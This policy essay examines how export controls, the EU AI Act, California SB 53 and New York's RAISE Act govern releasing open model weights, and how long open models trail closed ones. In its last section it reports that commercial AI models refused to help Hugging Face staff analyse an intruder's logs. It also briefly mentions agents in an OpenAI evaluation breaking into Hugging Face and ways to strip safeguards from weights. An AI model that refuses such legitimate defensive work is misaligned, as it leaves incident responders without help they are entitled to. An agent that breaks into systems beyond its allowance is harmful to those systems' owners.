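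Scientists objected to the approach. Andrew Pekosz, an American virologist, told CIDRAP News that export licences were meant for tangible things that clearly appear on a list, and that applying them to a manuscript was very odd. Fouchier warned that hundreds of papers a year on listed pathogens might need licences across the European Union. He added that H7N9, another bird flu virus then killing people in China, was not on the list, so the ruling did not affect his plans to study it. Defenders of the licence can reply that a method for making a virus more dangerous may be more useful to an attacker than a sample, and that controls on samples alone would not cover it.

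The district court's reasoning would apply fairly easily to model weights if the European Union added them to its export-control list. A company that trains a model for customers clearly has a practical goal, so it could not avoid the rules by calling its work basic research. A university would have a better argument for a model built to test a theory, but the court would not let the university decide for itself whether the work was basic research. Uploading the weights to a server in the United States would be an electronic export from the Union, as Fouchier's email would have been.

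This could make European law stricter than the EAR for a first release, since publishing needs no licence under the EAR. The Dutch government applied the public-domain exemption only to information that was already public, and required a licence to publish Fouchier's findings. A developer in Amsterdam might therefore need permission to upload a listed model, while a competitor in California could upload a similar model without permission.

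## Rules that apply to the release of a model

Export licensing depends on a technology's destination and recipient. A newer group of laws puts duties on the developer. Whoever makes a sufficiently powerful model available must document it, assess its risks or report to a government, whatever the recipients' nationality. Publishing a model's weights takes them outside the deemed-export rule but triggers these duties. None of the newer laws discussed here requires a developer to get official permission before release.

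### The European Union's duties and the open-source exemption

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market, even if the model is free. The guidelines also apply the duties to providers outside the EU, so in principle the Act covers DeepSeek and Moonshot as well as Mistral in Paris. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

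As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page requires the provider of such a model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

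A provider that releases its model as open source is exempt from the two documentation duties and, if it is based outside the Union, from the duty to appoint a representative there. The European Commission reasons that published weights, together with information on the model's architecture and use, make the model fairly transparent. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required because weights reveal little about the training data.

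Many open-weight releases do not qualify for the exemption, because the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. This rules out research-only licences and those that require a separate agreement above a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licences do. A provider also loses the exemption if it lets academics use the model free but charges businesses. The licence may still include narrow safety terms, such as a ban on uses that would seriously endanger the public.

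The provider may verify users before they download the model if it does not unfairly discriminate against them, for example by country of origin. That condition could conflict with American export law. If BIS listed model weights again, a developer that vetted each applicant might have to turn away Chinese nationals, and could lose the European exemption for doing so. Posting the weights without vetting could satisfy both sets of rules.

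The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which means large-scale risk from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the limit in the former US export-control entry. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold. Open weights justify less paperwork because outsiders can inspect them, but inspection does not stop anyone from removing a dangerous model's safeguards, so there is good reason to treat models with systemic risk differently.

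A provider should estimate the computing needed to train its model before the main training run begins. If it expects to pass 10^25 operations, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, which may be months before it has a model to release. It can contest the classification by arguing that its model will be less capable than the leading ones, with test results or forecasts as support, but not by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

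According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must also evaluate the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft. The guidelines call for risk assessment throughout the model's life, with more thorough work before key decisions, which presumably include publishing the weights.

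Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the code describes open weights as hard to monitor after release. It therefore encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also test a model itself, demand better safeguards or require a recall. If the weights are open, a recall could remove only the provider's own copy. The early notice is more useful because it lets officials ask questions while the weights are still private.

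### American state laws and the voluntary federal review

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier developers", who have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish a report on matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them.

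SB 53 imposes further requirements on a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise its risk assessments in the release report. A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Only certain kinds of contribution count, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

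Under the law, making a model available for copying or modification counts as deployment, so the law covers open weights. But it sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer that describes the danger accurately and follows its own framework can publish the weights.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban was the only provision that could have stopped an open-weight release outright. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed it and brought the law close to California's, although New York requires developers to report safety incidents faster. Illinois has also taken up the subject in SB 315.

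President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary mechanism for AI companies and the government to cooperate on releasing frontier models. Mayer Brown reports that the developer that limited its release that month had first shown the government what its models could do. The developer called the limited release a "short-term step" while it worked with officials on a repeatable process for later models. Such a preview happens early enough to catch a problem even with open weights, but it is voluntary, so a developer that expects officials to object can skip it.

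| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Executive order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10^23 operations as a guide; systemic risk presumed above 10^25 | More than 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in revenue | Similar to California | The company chooses to take part |
| Required act | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary; testing and risk reduction for systemic risk | Release report; large developers add a risk framework and assessments | Similar to California | None; companies may preview models for officials |
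| Timing | Notice within two weeks of expecting to pass 10^25 | Report by the time of release; incidents within 15 days | Incidents within 72 hours | Before release |
| Enforcer | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general | None |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
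| Open weights | Partly exempt, unless the model has systemic risk | Covered | Covered | Voluntary |
| Universities | Covered if they place a model on the market; research before that is outside | No general exemption | The 2025 bill exempted academic research | Voluntary |
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | Yes | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Yes |

### Two proposals for deciding when to publish weights

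The state laws leave the release decision to the developer, and the EU requires providers to reduce risk but doesn't specify when a model is safe enough to publish. Two proposals would require specific evidence before anyone uploads the weights.

Özcan and colleagues wrote their paper in July 2025 and posted it as a preprint in February 2026. Under their tiered system, government AI safety institutes would first set risk thresholds and publish testing methods. Specialists in fields such as chemical weapons would help, and security agencies could contribute classified knowledge that the institutes would turn into usable guidance. The developer would then assess its model against these standards before releasing it.

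A developer could publish the weights of a model that stayed within the thresholds. If a model exceeded them but had clear scientific value, verified researchers might download it under conditions like those UK Biobank sets for its medical data. Other researchers could work in a "sandbox", a closed environment where they can use the model without receiving its weights. The developer would withhold any model it could not release safely.

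Özcan and colleagues recommend the safety case as a form of evidence. This approach, used by the UK's AI Security Institute, sets out precise claims about a system's safety, supported by evidence and reasoning. The proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it contains no thresholds of its own and does not make clear who would settle disagreements. The institutes would write the standards, and developers would apparently apply them. The institutes also have different priorities, with Britain's concentrating on frontier risks and Singapore's more on particular applications.

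The best argument for a common standard is that companies now reach different conclusions about similar models. Anthropic warned in 2025 that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. That July, DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on a combined index of general benchmarks. The comparison is only suggestive, because a model can do better on general tests and still be less useful to someone making a weapon.

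The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 gives developers a more detailed procedure. Before training, the developer estimates the gap between what the model could do with its safeguards and without them. This gap tends to widen as models get larger. After training, the developer runs worst-case tests and compares the results with existing tools. The tests go beyond fine-tuning, because attackers can also weaken the safeguards by editing the weights, merging them with another model's, or compressing them.

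The developer chooses between open release, restricted release and suspension by weighing four factors together: where people might use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after tampering, and how well society could cope. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user, from ordinary people using published tricks to groups with resources comparable to the developer's. They warn against assessing each kind separately, because the best-equipped users can do the difficult work for the others.

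The amount of outside checking depends on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them needs the most intensive testing and a third-party audit, one that matches them needs standardised tests, and one well below them needs only a simpler evaluation. Since open models have usually trailed closed ones, few releases would require the audit. These requirements are too lenient, because an open release can add considerable risk even if there is already a stronger closed model whose host supervises its use.

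The framework also leaves out the danger that a model escapes human control, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release makes this more likely. They leave the final decision on release to the developer.

Toh and Jain would instead give it to an independent body, which would assign each system to one of three access tiers based on its capability, its autonomy, its intended fields, and its purpose and safety record. Each system would go in the highest tier that any of these factors indicated, so a developer could not get a powerful model into a lower tier by calling it educational. The public could not download weights in the top tier. This would remove the developer's conflict of interest, but it would work across borders only if governments made developers accept the body's decisions.

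### A consortium and a company publish the same kind of model

Suppose a company and a university consortium have trained equally capable models from scratch, each with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and plan to publish the weights for anyone in Europe or California to download. The company has a turnover of €3 billion. The consortium is a separate non-profit with a budget of €60 million a year, and no single university controls it.

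Training for both models exceeds 10^25 operations, so neither can use the EU's open-source exemption. Each model's provider must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its systemic risks, prepare the documentation, and meet the copyright and training-data duties. The Commission usually considers a consortium's coordinator the provider, although the consortium itself can be the provider. The universities should settle who the provider is before training starts, because the notice may already be due at that point.

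The consortium might argue that it has no duties because it is not releasing the model in the course of a commercial activity, which the Act requires for placing a model on the market. The Commission gives this argument some support, since it regarded small research models from non-commercial groups as unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. But it also counts free uploads as placing a model on the market and names consortia as possible providers, so relying on the argument would be risky. The maximum fine would be €90 million for the company (3 per cent of its turnover) and €15 million for the consortium (a quarter of its annual budget).

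In California, both are frontier developers and must publish a release report. Only the company has enough revenue to count as large, so only it must publish a risk framework and assess catastrophic risks. The consortium could release an equally dangerous model without doing either, and would not face SB 53's civil penalties. The result might change if a single large university trained the model, because many research universities take in more than $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospitals. If the consortium had used a more efficient method and needed only 9 × 10^25 operations, it would not be a frontier developer.

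Under Tse and colleagues' framework, both developers' models would go through the same tests, because the tests depend on what a model can do. Neither computing power nor revenue would exempt the consortium. However, the consortium would probably need outside help with the tampering tests, and nobody could make either developer follow the framework.

The European limit can also treat two models differently when they take the same amount of computation to train. Suppose two smaller models each take 9 × 10^24 operations to train on examples written by another AI model. The company generated the examples for its model privately, using another 2 × 10^24 operations. The Commission counts these operations, including any spent on examples the company threw away, so the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the Act presumes systemic risk.

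The consortium used equally good examples that someone else had published. It would apparently not have to count the computation used to produce them, so its total would stay at 9 × 10^24. If it releases the model under a suitable licence, it needs only a copyright policy and a training summary. The Commission could still designate the model as having systemic risk, but others might already have downloaded the weights by then.

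### Whether such rules favour large firms

Critics argue that large companies can absorb the cost of these rules more easily than their smaller competitors. For example, tests and audits costing $2 million would add 0.5 per cent to the cost of a $400 million model, but 20 per cent to that of a $10 million one. A consortium may also have to hire lawyers and security specialists for a single release, whereas a large company already employs them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of seeking regulation that would entrench its position, and blamed it for state rules that he said harmed start-ups.

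Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that SB 53 was written to exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic had supported the exemption. The exemption covers the most demanding duties, but smaller frontier developers still have to publish release reports. European law also spares most firms that adapt someone else's model. The European Commission generally treats a firm as the new provider only if its changes use more than a third of the computing that trained the original. If the original took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, a firm could add up to 4 × 10^25 without taking on a provider's duties.

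This is a good answer for most start-ups, but a weaker one for developers of open weights. They have to find a model's faults before release, often without subscription income to pay for the search. The risk justifies the additional tests, but they may still lead a developer to keep its model closed. Fixed computing thresholds will also cover smaller developers as training gets cheaper, unless governments raise the thresholds. The Commission has the power to raise them.

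Exempting small developers lowers their costs but leaves their models unchecked. Governments could instead pay safety institutes to test models for universities and small companies. The consortium would then answer the same questions as the company without spending a large part of its budget to do so.

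## What controls on release achieve, and what they cost

When a developer withholds a model's weights, outsiders have to wait only until someone else publishes weights with the same capabilities. Most estimates from 2026 put that wait at four to seven months. The value of this delay depends on who has to wait and what defenders do in the meantime.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight model trailed the best model of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, slightly more than the three months it had found for 2023 to 2025. Epoch combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. For each day, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test was lenient, because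 an open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in as few as 5 per cent of the random resamplings Epoch used to estimate its margin of error. The gap would have been six months if Epoch had required the open model's score itself to be higher.

Even six months may be too low an estimate of the gap between open and closed models. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for public ones, and that leading companies sometimes keep their best models unreleased. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also mentions that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them may use outside hosts that serve open models badly.

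*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measured only hacking ability. The best open model was Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released that June. On 70 short tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated company networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few networks and they lack the active defenders of a well-run company. In AISI's 2025 tests, open models had been six to ten months behind.

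Later results do not show the gap continuing to close. In August, Z.AI published scores showing that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of finding known software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But when Epoch AI combined several cyber tests in October, it put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models (*Open-weight models*). A September test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly showed a gap of about seven months.

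The gap between open and closed models is also uneven. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, which asked models to turn 41 recent flaws in a web browser's code engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choosing, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) was premature in arguing a month earlier that progress in open models made it pointless to debate restricting Anthropic's Mythos. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest American closed models.

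These lags apply to a developer at the frontier. A company whose model is weaker than the best open one delays hardly anyone by withholding it. Not everyone can use an open model once it is released. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. But those who can use one may find it cheap. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

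### A model of who has to wait

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* uses a mathematical model to compare four policies: hosted access only, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with the usual safeguards, and open weights with almost none. The policies affect three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or a well-organised criminal group, can look for a substitute if the developer withholds the weights. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are scattered organisations and software maintainers, many of them short of money.

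Under restriction, sophisticated adversaries obtain an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ_S per year, and defenders at a rate of λ_D, so their average waits are 1/λ_S and 1/λ_D years. If a group has several routes to a substitute, its overall rate is the sum of the rates for each route. The paper assumes that the two groups' waits are independent, that a substitute is either adequate or useless, and that the developer keeps to its announced policy. It scores each policy as the benefits of using the model minus the harm and a one-time loss for weights that nobody can take back. Harm rises with the adversaries' advantage over defenders and with opportunistic misuse.

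The main result is that withholding gives sophisticated adversaries more access than defenders, on average, exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. For example, a spy agency may obtain a substitute while a small hospital is still waiting for one it can afford and legally use. This does not by itself make release the better policy, because opportunistic attackers have few other ways to get the capability and gain nearly all of it from a release.

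A calculation shows how the lag matters. Releasing a model adds q × e^(−λt) to a group's expected capability t years ahead, where q is the model's usefulness to the group and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would otherwise still have no substitute. This example assumes that t is one year, q is 1 for both defenders and adversaries, and defenders would otherwise wait 12 months on average for a substitute. It also assumes that a unit of capability prevents as much harm in defenders' hands as it causes in adversaries' hands, and that opportunistic misuse and the irreversible loss together add 0.15 to the harm from release.

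| Adversaries' average wait | Release adds to defenders | Release adds to adversaries | Other harm | Net effect of release | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.368 | 0.050 | 0.15 | +0.168 | Release |
| 7 months | 0.368 | 0.180 | 0.15 | +0.038 | Release |
| 10 months | 0.368 | 0.301 | 0.15 | −0.083 | Withhold |

With a four-month wait for a substitute, 95 per cent of the adversaries would have one within the year anyway, so withholding mostly holds back defenders. Withholding becomes the better choice when the wait is just under eight months, but this threshold is sensitive to the size of the other harm. If that harm is 0.20 instead of 0.15, withholding is already better at seven months.

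The three waits are AISI's lag figures from 2025 and 2026, and the other inputs are invented. A lag between release dates only approximates an adversary's wait, since a thief could wait less and a group without suitable computers could wait longer.

The assumption that defenders wait a year matters most. If the most likely substitute is a foreign open-weight model, defenders can download it on the same day as everyone else. If both groups wait four months, release adds 0.050 to each, the two amounts cancel, and only the other harm remains. Withholding is then only slightly better, because opportunistic attackers could also download the foreign model. The paper's assumption that the waits are independent excludes a single event that ends the wait for both groups. The argument that withholding hurts defenders more therefore holds only if something else slows them, such as procurement rules,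 a hardware shortage or a policy against using Chinese models.

The paper's full comparison assumes average waits of about 13 months for adversaries and 17 for defenders. Under those assumptions, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model 1.72 years before everyone else, which does slightly better than releasing it at once with safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, open weights with safeguards came first in 43.6 per cent, early access for defenders in 31.3 per cent, hosted access in 18.3 per cent and nearly unrestricted weights in 6.8 per cent. These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range of inputs tested. A wider range raised the share for hosted access to 32.3 per cent, and a narrower one cut it to 7.7 per cent. The paper is more useful for its list of what a regulator would have to measure, which includes how long adversaries actually take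 to find a substitute and how much protection defenders produce once they have a model.

### Withholding a paper

An idea is harder to keep from others than a file, because they can arrive at it independently. OpenAI did not publish the training method behind o1, its first reasoning model. In January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and described how it was trained. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that DeepSeek did this under severe American restrictions on the chips it could buy.

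The arithmetic of several routes also applies to ideas. If six groups are working on a problem and each would need two years on average, the first will solve it in four months on average. That group may keep the answer secret, but a developer that withholds its own paper cannot count on that.

Each group that solves the problem must still pay for its own training run. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of the most advanced runs at least doubles each year and that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power. Withholding weights therefore delays almost everyone who could use a model but not train one. Withholding a paper on training methods mainly delays organisations that could afford to use the method, and those organisations also employ the people most likely to rediscover it.

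Some papers deserve more caution. A method that produced the same model with a tenth of the computing would let many more groups train one, including some that could never have found the method themselves. If a paper describes an attack, the need for caution depends partly on whether developers can fix the weakness. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* takes two of its main quantities from an earlier analysis of AI publication by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who asked whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether defenders could absorb it and deploy a remedy. A self-reviewer can usually give a partial answer to the second question, but answering the first requires knowing what competitors have found and not published.

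### Routes that neither rule closes

Self-review and nationality checks both work at the moment when somebody decides to share something. A capability can spread without any such decision.

A stricter licence rule adds little protection against theft. Someone who breaks into a developer's computers will not apply for a licence, and export law already forbids what they do with the weights. Protection depends on the developer's security. Withholding a model also makes it a more attractive target, since nobody needs to steal weights that are free to download.

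Staff who leave take their knowledge with them. An American citizen or green-card holder can see everything in a laboratory without a deemed-export licence and later accept a job abroad. Sending controlled documents to the new employer could still be an illegal export, but officials cannot inspect what an engineer remembers. Just Security reports that China's recruitment programmes have approached leading researchers who had no ties to the country. A check of nationality or foreign connections would have given no grounds for flagging them.

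A developer can also train its model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. The developer needs only hosted access, and if the host would refuse to sell it access directly, it can buy through an intermediary. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry, a company that had tested GLM-5.2, suggested the model might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. This is unproven, and Z.AI, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios. If the suggestion is right, a closed model's abilities reached the public within months even though its weights never left the company. Hosts can look for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts, but they may be unable to distinguish a customer who collects answers slowly from other busy customers.

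Releases by developers abroad are the largest gap in these controls, because they are lawful and open. American chip controls cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a finished model, and Chinese law does not prevent it either. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes that China's 2023 rules on generative AI require security assessments of some public services but exclude research and internal use, and that a 2025 government plan calls for cross-border open-source communities. Unless China changes this policy, a California developer's refusal to release a model will mostly affect which country's model people download.

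### What restriction costs

American AI depends heavily on people from abroad. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, roughly 70 per cent of its leading researchers were born or educated outside the country. Just Security, citing MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker, reports that 38 per cent of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. It also reports that 72 per cent of China-educated AI researchers worked at American institutions.

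These numbers show what the United States could lose, but not how many people a stricter rule would drive away. But the worry has some basis. According to a report in The Information, cited by Just Security, officials considered barring foreign employees of American laboratories from the most advanced models, and dropped the idea from the June 2026 executive order only after companies objected. A Chinese doctoral student choosing between employers in San Francisco and Hangzhou would have reason to consider that, even though the ban never took effect.

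Restriction also makes research harder to check. AISI warns about open weights but says that certain kinds of safety research require them, including some by its own Model Transparency team. A researcher with hosted access can query a model but usually can't examine its internal workings. Open weights also give researchers a fixed version that the provider cannot alter or withdraw. A team halfway through an experiment on Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 would have had to stop until the model was available again, and could not have repeated the work if Anthropic had changed the model in the meantime. Developers can reduce this problem by lending weights to chosen institutes, provided that those chosen include small university groups that might prove the developer wrong.

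Defenders sometimes need weights too. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* reports that Hugging Face's staff tried to use commercial AI models to sort through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the job with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence private. This is only one incident, and providers of commercial models could avoid such refusals by giving verified responders an emergency exemption.

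In June 2026, the licence requirement for Anthropic's models cut off businesses and government users in countries allied with the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey in England, stress that these customers had no warning and no contractual remedy. They conclude that access to the best models is a privilege that the producing country can withdraw in days, even from allies. They advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, share computing facilities and keep open-weight models in reserve.

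The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so a control meant to keep American technology from China may lead British or Polish agencies to rely on Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski admit that relying on these models also carries political risk. They do not show that any government has switched. The shutdown was brief, but a ministry planning a system for ten years would be unwise to ignore it.

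### Whether the delay is worth having

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting AI without offering a supervised alternative pushes its use out of sight, as people turn to unapproved tools, providers outside Western regulation, or smuggled equipment. He cites a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips before American prosecutors broke it up in 2025. He also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity managers, 69 per cent of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools.

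The smuggling case shows that determined buyers evade controls, but smuggled chips cost more and arrive late, which is part of a control's purpose. The survey covers office workers who ignore their employers' rules, so it is weak evidence about who would turn to covert use if a developer kept its weights closed. Gomes is more persuasive about poorer countries. Many of them cannot train a large model or rent enough computing at home, so their practical choice is between running somebody's open weights and sending their data to a foreign company. An affordable monitored service would weaken his objection, and he accepts that it would allow more of the use to be audited.

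AISI defends delay by arguing that it gives defenders time to prepare. While only closed models have a capability, defenders can use them to find and fix flaws before attackers get an open version. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that defenders gain from openness because a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. This is a good reason to give hospitals extra time before an open release, provided that they can use it.

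Z.AI's evaluation of GLM-5.3 with vetted partners gave them a head start of two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* gives a formula for the chance that a defender finishes deploying protection before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute:

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

Here τ is the length of the head start in years, and μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection. Suppose adversaries need seven months on average. At the paper's illustrative deployment rate, defenders need nearly five months on average, so a two-week head start succeeds about 9 per cent of the time and an unlimited one only about 59 per cent. If defenders need two weeks on average, the two-week head start succeeds about 60 per cent of the time.

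How quickly software is repaired therefore matters at least as much as how long release is delayed. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. Because attackers with an open model can use published fixes in this way, a delay protects only users whose updates arrive in time.

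Governments have begun to organise the repair of flaws found with the help of AI. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks and ranks these flaws and passes them to the people who can fix them. It was already taking reports, but the announcement gave no figures for how quickly flaws were fixed.
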